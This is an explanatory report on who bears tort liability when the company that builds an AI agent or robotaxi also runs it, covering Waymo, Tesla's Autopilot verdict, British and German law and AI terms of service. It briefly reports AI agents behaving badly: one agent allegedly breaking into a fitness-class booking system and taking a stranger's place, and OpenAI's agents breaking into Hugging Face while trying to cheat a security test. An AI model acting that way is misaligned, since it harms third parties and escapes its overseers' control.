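# Liability when the developer is also the operator of an autonomous AI agent

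## What changes when the company that built an agent also runs it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little human direction at each step. People harmed by an agent will usually seek compensation under tort law, which covers wrongs between parties who need not have a contract with each other. Courts have long dealt with machines that one company makes and someone else uses, but they have much less experience with companies that run the autonomous systems they build, as robotaxi firms do and AI developers do with some of their agents. Two road accidents illustrate the difference.

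According to her lawyers, Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025), Jenifer Hanki was cycling in a San Francisco bike lane on February 16, 2025, when a passenger in a stopped Waymo taxi opened a rear door into her path. The collision threw her into the next lane, where a second Waymo, moving toward the curb for a drop-off, struck her. Neither car had a driver. Waymo develops the driving system and runs the taxis. Hanki sued Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, alleging that the cars' "Safe Exit" system, which should alert passengers to nearby cyclists, failed and that the company's way of dropping off passengers was unsafe.

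Landon Embry died in Utah in 2022 when a Tesla Model 3 hit the back of his motorcycle at 75 to 80 miles per hour. The driver had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's supervision. Embry's parents sued the people in the car, the car's owner, Tesla and dozens of its affiliates, the news site Quartz reported. Embry was on a motorcycle and Hanki on a bicycle, but a cyclist hit by a supervised car could sue the same kinds of defendants. Those defendants also have good reason to blame one another. At a 2025 trial in Miami over another fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla blamed only the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, Fortune (2025) reported. The plaintiffs had sued him separately, and that case settled.

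### The roles

The developer is the company that builds and trains a system. The operator is the party that runs the system while it acts and can watch and stop it. The user is the person or business that gives the system its task. In Utah, Tesla was the developer and the driver was both operator and user, so the car was a user-run tool, meaning a system that the customer runs and has to supervise. In San Francisco, Waymo was both developer and operator, or a "developer-operator", and its passengers were users. EU law and several US bills also use the term "deployer" for a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The deployer is often the operator, but not always.

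Hanki and Embry were third parties, meaning they were harmed by a system they neither ran nor used, and had no contract about it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved in the treatment. Unlike the driver, the patient has no influence over the risk, and third parties are mostly in the patient's position.

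The same terms apply to software. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him a place in a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took someone else's place. The Australian was the user, and the person who lost the place was a third party. Who the operator was depends on where the agent ran and who could have stopped it.

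### The routes to compensation

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents, gives the example of a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking, and a customer falls in. The owner should have foreseen the danger and closed the hatch. The injured person normally has to prove both that the owner was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Lawfare explains that a defendant's failure to follow its industry's safety standards counts heavily against it, but this helps the injured person less in a field where few standards exist yet.

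Strict liability holds a defendant liable for harm they caused, whether or not they took care. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even after taking every reasonable precaution. In the United States, one branch of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, which are unusual activities that stay risky even when people carry them out carefully.

Product liability holds a maker responsible for harm caused by a defect in its product, such as a portable charger that catches fire in normal use. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe the US version as strict liability for commercial sellers, covering defects in design, manufacture or the accompanying information. It is less clear whether an AI agent is a product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the US distinction between products and services as unsettled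 and says agents have features of both. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, however, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong committed by another who acts for it. If an electrician wires a house badly and causes a fire, the electrician's employer pays. The usual test is whether the employer controls how the work is done as well as what the result should be. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend the doctrine to AI agents. But it requires that somebody else committed a wrong, and the law firm Ashurst points out that an AI system has no legal personality.

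An indemnity is a contractual promise by one party to cover another's losses. Suppose a hotel licenses a booking agent from a developer that has agreed to indemnify it. If the agent's mistake costs a guest money, the hotel compensates the guest and the developer repays the hotel. The indemnity determines which company bears the loss in the end, but the guest can still claim against the hotel. A third party has no such contract to rely on, so its claim generally rests on negligence.

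### Four arrangements for AI agents

In the simplest arrangement, the user downloads a model and runs it on hardware that the user owns or rents. The developer cannot see what happens next and cannot recall the copies. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum proposal, would hold whoever runs the model responsible for its actions, including a private person running DeepSeek, a Chinese model, at home.

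In other cases, a business builds a developer's model into its own service, such as a shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes here between the model provider and the agent provider. The model often runs on the developer's servers, but the business writes the instructions and decides which tools the agent may use, so neither company sees the whole agent.

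A hosted agent runs on servers that its developer controls but works on a task set by a user. For example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and the agent searches for and books them.

Finally, a developer may run an agent for its own purposes, such as testing, research or writing its own code. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test that involved no customer.

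The arrangements differ in who usually has practical control, but contracts or settings can change this. For example, a developer may promise a business customer not to keep or inspect its data.

| Arrangement | Who can watch the agent | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who can read its records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | The user | The user | The user; the developer can only offer a new version | The user, if the user keeps any |
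| Model inside a business's service | The business sees the actions; the developer sees at most what goes into and out of the model | The business; the developer can cut off access to a model it hosts | The business changes instructions and tools; the developer changes the model | Each holds a part |
| Hosted agent | The developer; the user sees what the interface displays | Both | The developer; the user can only adjust the task and settings | The developer; the user sees a part |
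| Agent run for the developer's own purposes | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Many real products don't fit a single row of the table. A coding agent may act on the user's laptop while the model behind it runs on the developer's servers, and a business may build its agent on an open model that a third company hosts in the cloud. The hosted agent is the disputed case, because its developer has most of the control but the user chose the goal. Whether that makes the developer the operator needs separate treatment.

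The last row, the Hugging Face break-in, is the clearest case of a company running an agent it built. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how a Harvard group sorts AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them. The most troubling class, the "wolves", consists of dangerous systems without meaningful oversight or an identifiable responsible party. Farrar presents the break-in as one version of that scenario, but it seems not to fit the last part of the description, because OpenAI was identifiable as the responsible party even though it evidently lost control of its agents for a time. A company that can watch and stop its agent may still fail to do so well, and that failure is a reason to hold the company responsible.

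### What merging the roles settles

When the developer and operator are different parties, the developer can argue that the system worked as described and the operator failed to supervise it. The operator can reply that it used the system as the developer intended and the system was defective. The injured person, who saw neither the design work nor the supervision, has to show which of them failed, or sue both and hope that whichever one loses can pay. A company that did both jobs cannot shift blame this way, because bad design and bad supervision are both its own failures. The claimant therefore no longer has to show which party was at fault.

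Combining the two roles also weakens the developer's defence that it could not foresee how the agent would be used. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), current tort law for AI depends on how much control the user has over the output and how far the developer could foresee the uses and harms. A company that releases a general-purpose model can often argue that it could not have anticipated what a customer would do with it. This argument appears to have some force in English law. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* concludes that the developer of such a model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses, while the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be. A developer that runs the agent itself has chosen the task, the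 tools and the setting, so it can hardly claim that the use was unforeseeable, though it may still fail to foresee what the agent does.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026).

Combining the roles of developer and operator may disadvantage the claimant in one respect. Weil and colleagues describe US product liability as applying to commercial sellers. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers for its own tests has sold nothing, so the claimant may be unable to invoke strict liability, as Embry's parents did against Tesla, and may have to rely on negligence.

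### What it leaves open

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, judges who consider AI useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. Claimants would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. A company that runs the agent it built has more ways to be careless than a company that only supplies one, because it is also responsible for monitoring. But holding both roles does not determine how careful the company has to be, and nobody has yet established how much monitoring is enough.

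Cause also remains difficult to prove, though opinions differ on how difficult. Anat Lior of Drexel University argues, also in Axios, that courts need not always look inside the system. If an autonomous car runs a red light, for example, a court may infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants negligence law to adopt a general rule of this sort, modelled on the malfunction rule in product liability. Herbosch sees little new in the problem, because courts in medical malpractice cases already deal with uncertainty about whether a treatment affected the outcome. But fault is harder to infer from an agent's actions, because people agree on what a car should do at a red light but not on how an agent should behave halfway through a long task on the internet. The claimant may therefore need the agent's records, which only the developer-operator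 holds. After the Hugging Face incident, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. The new EU directive presumes a defect if the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to produce.

The user may also share responsibility. Even in Hanki's case, where the cars had no drivers, a passenger opened the door. Users of hosted agents play a larger part because they start the task. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies the control test from employment law and finds that it mostly weighs against holding the user liable. The paper argues that someone who tells an agent to "arrange a speaking slot" decides neither whom it contacts nor what terms it offers, so liability for harmful methods should fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent so unconstrained. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that a user's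 failure to step in cannot shift the blame if the developer's design prevents the user from seeing what the agent's sub-agents are doing. A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026 when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

Those arguments are strongest when the user is innocent. Weil and colleagues would hold users liable for misuse, and Interface warns that people who know they will never pay damages may deploy highly autonomous agents without much thought. When a developer runs the agent for its own purposes, no separate user shares the blame.

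Which losses the law covers may matter more for agents than for cars. Weil and colleagues define the general duty of care in US negligence law in terms of foreseeable physical injuries, which clearly include Hanki's. An agent that never leaves the internet is more likely to make people lose money, privacy or a place in a fitness class. Financial loss without injury or property damage, which lawyers call "pure economic loss", is harder to recover. Ramakrishnan would expand the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Unless courts accept something like this, a third party could prove that one company carelessly built and ran the agent and still recover nothing.

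## Who pays when a robotaxi causes harm?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Waymo dominates the American market, and a person hurt by one of its cars has a claim against a company that is both developer and operator. American states have been passing laws on automated driving since 2011, and Britain and Germany have since passed their own. What a victim must prove differs considerably among the three countries.

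Suppose a robotaxi in San Francisco turns right across a bike lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. She has hospital bills and a wrecked bicycle, and she cannot work for two months.

### The claim in California

The cyclist would sue Waymo. If a part seems to have failed, she might also sue the company that made the car or the sensor. In Austin and Atlanta, where passengers hail Waymo's cars through Uber, she might also sue Uber because it cleans and repairs the cars (Walker Smith and Wansley, *Regulating Robotaxis*, 2026). But Waymo accepts responsibility for its driving system in every city, according to *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* (2026), an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, so a victim can usually deal with one company.

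Her simplest claim is that the car drove carelessly. She has to prove that Waymo owed her a duty of care, that the driving breached it, that the breach injured her, and what losses she suffered. Most of the evidence is the same as in any road accident, such as photographs, witness statements and video. Traffic law also helps her. California requires a driver who turns across a bike lane to move into the lane before turning. Under the state's Evidence Code, courts presume carelessness when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law exists to prevent.

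She could also claim that the driving system is defective. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) lists examples of defects, including an algorithm that fails to predict how pedestrians behave, a faulty sensor, and a failure to disclose the conditions in which the system works. In California, the cyclist can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states would require her to show that a safer design was feasible. Waymo might object that it sells rides, not cars, though Greenberg Traurig reports that courts increasingly treat the driving system as a product.

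Vicarious liability matters if a human employee made the mistake. Robotaxi companies employ remote workers who can suggest a path when a car gets stuck, and in late 2023 Cruise's cars needed such help every four to five miles. The company pays, as any employer would, if a remote worker sent the car through the bike lane. If the software chose the path alone, no employee did anything wrong, and the cyclist has to rely on her other claims.

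Waymo can argue that she was careless too, perhaps because she was riding at night without a light. A California jury that agreed would reduce her compensation by her share of the blame.

None of this produces money quickly. The cyclist's health insurer normally pays the hospital first and recovers the cost from any later settlement. Waymo or its liability insurer pays only once the two sides settle or a court gives judgment. In the dozen or so "no-fault" states, by contrast, a motor insurer covers medical bills up to a limit, regardless of who caused the crash. The company should at least be able to pay in the end. Walker Smith and Wansley note that California requires a company to prove it could pay a $5 million judgment before getting a permit for automated cars, whereas South Carolina requires an ordinary motorist to carry only $25,000 of cover for one person's injuries.

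### Judging the driving or proving a defect

To win a claim for careless driving, the cyclist has to show what the car did. A software defect claim generally also requires her to show why the car did it, which is much harder for an outsider.

A 2018 accident illustrates the difference. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The safety driver, who was looking at her phone, also failed to react. If the car is judged as a driver, a lawyer needs little evidence beyond the 5.6 seconds, because an attentive person who saw a pedestrian that early would have slowed down. To prove a defect, the lawyer has to explain the misclassification, which requires engineers,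 access to the company's code and test records, and in many states a worked-out alternative design.

Experts of this kind can cost more than a claim for a modest injury or a dented door is worth, and most collisions are minor. Waymo estimates on its *Safety Impact* page that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. If victims could recover only by proving a defect, those with small claims would probably drop them or accept whatever the company offered.

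The company also has less reason to fight a claim about how one car drove, such as a failure to yield at a junction, than a claim that the design of its automated driver is defective. Walker Smith and Wansley write that every robotaxi in a fleet has, in a sense, the same driver. A verdict that the design is defective therefore casts doubt on thousands of cars and may encourage other victims to sue.

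American courts have not decided whether a car itself can drive negligently. In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors after a collision with one of its automated test cars in San Francisco, alleging only that the car had driven negligently. GM accepted in its reply that the car had to use reasonable care, but the parties settled, so no court ruled on the point. Greenberg Traurig describes a continuing debate among scholars over a "reasonable computer driver" standard, which no legislature has adopted.

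One objection to such a standard is that it is too lenient. A robotaxi can look in every direction at once and never gets tired, so it may be able to avoid a crash that no human could. If it fails to, a court that expects only human care will find no fault. A defect claim can cover this failure if the victim can show that better software was feasible. Some features also have no human counterpart. Jenifer Hanki's complaint that Waymo's "Safe Exit" alert did not work, for example, is hard to describe as careless driving. Victims therefore need both kinds of claim, but the driving claim covers the ordinary case, in which the car drove worse than a competent human would.

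### Who counts as the driver

A claim about driving is simpler if the law identifies a driver. Several states have done so, though mostly to enforce traffic laws. Florida treats the automated driving system itself as the operator while it is engaged. Under this rule the passenger isn't the driver, but software can't pay damages, so a victim still needs legal grounds to sue the company. A 2017 Texas law instead named the system's owner as the operator, but solely for assessing compliance with traffic laws. Arizona lets police cite the company that tests or deploys the car. A judge in an injury case could draw on any of these rules, but none requires the judge to do so.

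Until July 1, 2026, California law gave police no explicit way to act against a company when its driverless car broke a traffic rule. Under AB 1777, which took effect that day, an officer who sees a violation can issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." According to Greenberg Traurig, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles considers these notices when deciding on permits. The law also requires a hotline for emergency services, a voice link to the company's remote staff, and the ability to move cars out of an area within two minutes of a police request.

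AB 1777 is for police and regulators, and a notice doesn't compensate anyone. The notice could still help the cyclist, because it is an officer's record, made at the time, that the car broke a specific rule, and her lawyer can base the negligence claim on that rule. Courts have had only a few months to consider the separate question of whether a jury may see the notice itself.

Congress has so far left compensation to the states. The main federal bill, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. States could no longer ban the sale of automated vehicles that have one. But the bill provides that compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so a company with a perfect safety case could still lose a lawsuit brought by an injured cyclist. The bill passed a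 House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) reported in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the full committee had still not agreed on the bill by mid-June.

By contrast, the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, a bill from August 2026, would abolish common-law liability for failing to build or equip a vehicle beyond what federal safety standards require. According to its stated purpose, it would apply to design-defect claims. A claim that the car drove carelessly would seem to survive, because it concerns how the company used the car, not how it built it. If the bill passed, the difference between the two kinds of claim would matter even more to victims.

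### The same crash in London and Berlin

In Britain and Germany, the cyclist would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

| | California | Great Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes her compensation | The robotaxi company | The car's insurer | The car's holder, and the holder's insurer |
| What she must prove | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused her injury | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | That the car injured her while in operation |
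| If she was careless too | She receives less | She receives less | She receives less |
| Upper limit | None in general | None for injury; £1.2 million for property | €10 million for injury and €2 million for property, per accident |

The British rule comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to the injured person. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else liable to that person, such as a manufacturer whose software was defective. Any dispute about the software is between two companies that can afford experts, and an injured cyclist doesn't have to wait for the outcome. She may still have to argue about cause. If she swerved into the car's path, for example, the insurer can argue that she caused the accident.

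The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds two regulated roles, which largely correspond to developer and operator. An "authorised self-driving entity" must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company can hold both roles, as Waymo presumably would. The Act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", so British regulators will also compare the machine with a person. Both roles carry duties to the regulator, but victims still claim under the 2018 Act. Britain is introducing the system in stages, and as of June 2025 the government aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

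Germany needed less new law. Its Road Traffic Act already made the "holder" of a car, meaning whoever keeps it and uses it on their own account, strictly liable for injuries it causes in operation. The holder escapes liability only in cases of force majeure, such as a natural disaster, and a software failure is very unlikely to qualify. The victim can claim directly against the holder's insurer. For a robotaxi fleet, the holder would normally be the company that runs it. When Germany legalised driverless vehicles in 2021, it kept this rule and applied the liability limits in the table, which are double those for ordinary cars. To recover losses above those limits, a victim has to prove fault or a defect.

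The 2021 law also requires "technical supervision" by a person who can remotely switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't steer or watch the road continuously. When the car signals that it cannot continue, the supervisor must assess the manoeuvres it proposes. If the car stops in a safe position, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. The holder must make sure that someone performs these tasks and must insure that person too. A supervisor who makes a careless mistake can be personally liable, but the victim has little reason to pursue an employee when the holder is liable anyway.

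German and British victims thus don't have to choose between a claim about how the car drove and a claim that it was defective. The cyclist in California does, and the driving claim gives her much of the same benefit only if the car visibly did something wrong. If the car behaved as a careful driver would have and still hit her, she would probably recover damages in Germany but not in California.

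### What else robotaxis should pay for

Crashes are only one of the costs that robotaxis can impose on other people. Walker Smith and Wansley examine others: pollution, road wear, congestion and surveillance by the cars' cameras and sensors. They explicitly exclude traffic injuries, but their argument is still relevant to liability because it explains what can go wrong when the law makes one kind of transport, but not others, pay its full costs.

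Walker Smith and Wansley give robotaxis a qualified welcome, partly for political reasons. About 92% of American households have a motor vehicle, and their members resist higher fuel taxes, parking charges and insurance requirements. A handful of fleet companies are easier to regulate than millions of drivers, at least until robotaxis become popular. Uber established itself in many cities before governments could enforce their rules, and Walker Smith and Wansley want legislators to act before robotaxi companies do the same. They propose that all robotaxis be electric or use alternative fuels, that cities charge for scarce road space, and that regulators limit what companies may do with sensor data.

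Walker Smith and Wansley worry most about monopoly. A large fleet can pick up its next passenger nearby and spread the cost of software over more rides, so the biggest company tends to get bigger. If people then give up their cars, they will have no alternative when fares rise. Walker Smith and Wansley would let any company enter the market, ban contracts that lock riders in, and give riders access to competing fleets in one place. In case competition fails, they would also require transparent fares that don't depend on who the rider is, and enough vehicles for an emergency. They also think competition improves safety, because independently developed systems are less likely to fail in the same way and might one day back each other up.

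A charge that falls only on robotaxis can lead people to go back to driving their own cars. Walker Smith and Wansley would ideally apply each charge to all forms of travel. Where that is impossible, they would apply it to motor vehicles, then fleets, then automated vehicles, and to robotaxis alone only as a last resort. EU countries generally require liability insurance ranging from millions of euros to unlimited cover, at least a hundred times the minimum in most American states. By the same reasoning, Walker Smith and Wansley would raise the American minimums for everyone, but they accept the higher requirements for automated vehicles as a useful precedent.

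A robotaxi company that pays for every injury has to recover the cost through fares. A motorist with $25,000 of insurance and few savings can cause a far larger loss and leave the victim to bear most of it. This makes driving yourself look cheaper than it is, and if robotaxis are safer, the law is subsidising the more dangerous choice. It follows from Walker Smith and Wansley's argument that the law should make motorists carry more insurance, not let robotaxi companies pay less.

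### How often Waymo's cars hurt people

Most of the data on whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers is about one company, Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. Waymo's cars were in 9 crashes that injured cyclists, while human drivers would have been in about 65 over the same distance.

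Waymo compares the crash reports that federal regulators require for its own cars with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault, but only if the Waymo car hit something or was hit, so it leaves out a crash in which a robotaxi makes a cyclist swerve into a wall. Waymo raises the human drivers' injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

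Independent researchers have reached similar results with less data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied by city. According to IIHS's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample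 was small. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate how often their cars crash.

Insurance claims bear more directly on who pays, because they count how often someone sought compensation. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims 92% lower. The usual human benchmark includes many old cars without modern safety features, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% against human drivers in the newest cars. Waymo says the Swiss Re study is still in peer review.

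Injury figures somewhat overstate how safely robotaxis drive, because the cars are often empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of the automated cases and 66% of the human ones, and Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to empty cars. The figures for third parties are less affected, because an empty robotaxi can still hit a pedestrian, and Waymo's reductions for pedestrians and cyclists are larger than its overall figure. Deaths are too rare to support a comparison. At the national rate of about 1.33 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which Walker Smith and Wansley cite, human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over the entire distance Waymo has driven.

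None of these studies isolates the effect of liability. Human drivers are also liable for careless driving, and Waymo differs from them in its sensors, software, regulators and legal position. Good driving may also lead companies to accept liability, rather than result from it. Changing Lanes argues that companies accept liability when they are confident in their systems. Comparing states doesn't help much either. Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in Los Angeles or San Francisco, even though Arizona regulates it more lightly than California does. But human drivers also have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix, and a careless company can be sued in both states. Isolating the effect of liability would require comparing the same driving system on similar roads under different liability rules, for instance if one American state adopted Germany's strict liability and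 its neighbours did not.

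## Who pays when the user is supposed to supervise?

Nobody expects a robotaxi passenger to watch the road, but the maker of a tool that the customer operates can blame the customer for failing to supervise it. A federal jury in Miami considered this defence in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a driver using Autopilot had reached for his dropped phone.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

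On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers within the lane and holds a set speed. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The car kept steering, and its display warned him that the cruise control would no longer brake. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

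The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It ran the stop sign at a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

McGee admitted that he was partly responsible. He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, and he accepted that stopping at signs was his job. But he also testified that he had expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle.

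Tesla had evidence that McGee was a poor supervisor. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot shut off, but only until the driver put the car in park and then back in drive. McGee triggered 23 of these "strikeouts" in the three months he owned the car, including one on his final drive, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. Its manual limited automatic steering to highways and similar roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

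### How the jury divided the blame

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and inadequate warnings. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features whose absence the plaintiffs called a defect: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already could not be used on roads it was not designed for.

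Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot is a "Level 2" system, which in industry terms means that it steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible. Industry guidance left the driver to decide when to use such a system. Tesla also argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, which would have ended the case. Judge Beth Bloom rejected that argument in June 2025. She held that an injury can have several legal causes, and there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. A supervisor's carelessness therefore doesn't automatically excuse the maker, especially if the design makes carelessness more likely.

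The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owed only its share of those losses, which Insurance Journal (2026) breaks down as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) connects the punitive award with suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data, and with the company's tendency to overstate what Autopilot could do.

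McGee's share of the losses came to about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. He had settled with the victims earlier for an undisclosed amount. If a robotaxi had caused the same crash through its own bad driving, the victims could have claimed the whole $129 million from the company.

It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, and Marquette Law School notes that in most states a driver 67% at fault would recover nothing.

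### The appeal

Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial. Otherwise, it asked her to reduce the compensatory damages to $69 million, of which it would owe $23 million, and to remove or reduce the punitive damages. Tesla relied partly on a Florida appeals court's decision not to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, in which it said the evidence was materially identical. Bloom denied the motion in a decision made public on February 20, 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

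Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. The limit would reduce Tesla's total bill from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

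Even if the verdict survives, it shows only how one jury judged one set of facts. An earlier jury cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. More verdicts would give a better idea of how juries usually divide the blame, but Tesla often settles. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reported another settlement in September, over a 2023 crash into a parked fire truck.

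### When the driver may look away

McGee knew that he was responsible for the car and still trusted it to save him. British law tries to prevent this confusion by deciding in advance who has to watch the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The regulator deals with the company behind the system instead.

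The immunity has limits. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and they fail to do so within the time allowed, they become responsible again as a driver. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and seat belts. The immunity covers criminal offences but not compensation, which the victim claims from the car's insurer under the 2018 Act.

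Autopilot, as McGee used it, would not qualify, because it needs a driver who watches constantly. In Britain he would have been an ordinary driver with no immunity. But the Act will also make it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself. A company will therefore have to either tell customers they can stop watching and take responsibility for the driving, or tell them plainly that they must keep watching.

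"Level 3" cars drive themselves but need a human ready to take over. According to Greenberg Traurig, if the car asks too late or the human responds too slowly, both the maker and the human may be liable under American law. Some carmakers have abandoned Level 3 for this reason. Mercedes-Benz executives said in 2022 that the company would accept legal responsibility while its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, was driving. But Changing Lanes found that the American subscription terms keep the driver responsible as a "fallback-ready user" and limit the company's liability for negligence and product defects.

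### What the terms of service can do

AI companies write similar terms. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for "all Inputs" they submitted and "all Actions" that the service took in response. OpenAI's terms that year made users "responsible for Content", which covered both what they typed and what the system produced. OpenAI also required business customers to indemnify it against third-party claims arising from their use of the service, and capped its liability to a user at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater.

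These terms matter a great deal between the company and the user. If an agent books the wrong flight, the user has already agreed to take responsibility and accept a low limit on any compensation.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so its terms don't bind a third party. The person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class had not agreed to any terms with the agent's developer. The developer's duty to avoid harming strangers comes from tort law, and its customer cannot sign away a stranger's rights. Clauses that send disputes to private arbitration don't bind third parties either. Tesla's purchase agreement contains one, according to Changing Lanes, but Benavides and Angulo had not bought the car, and their case went to a jury.

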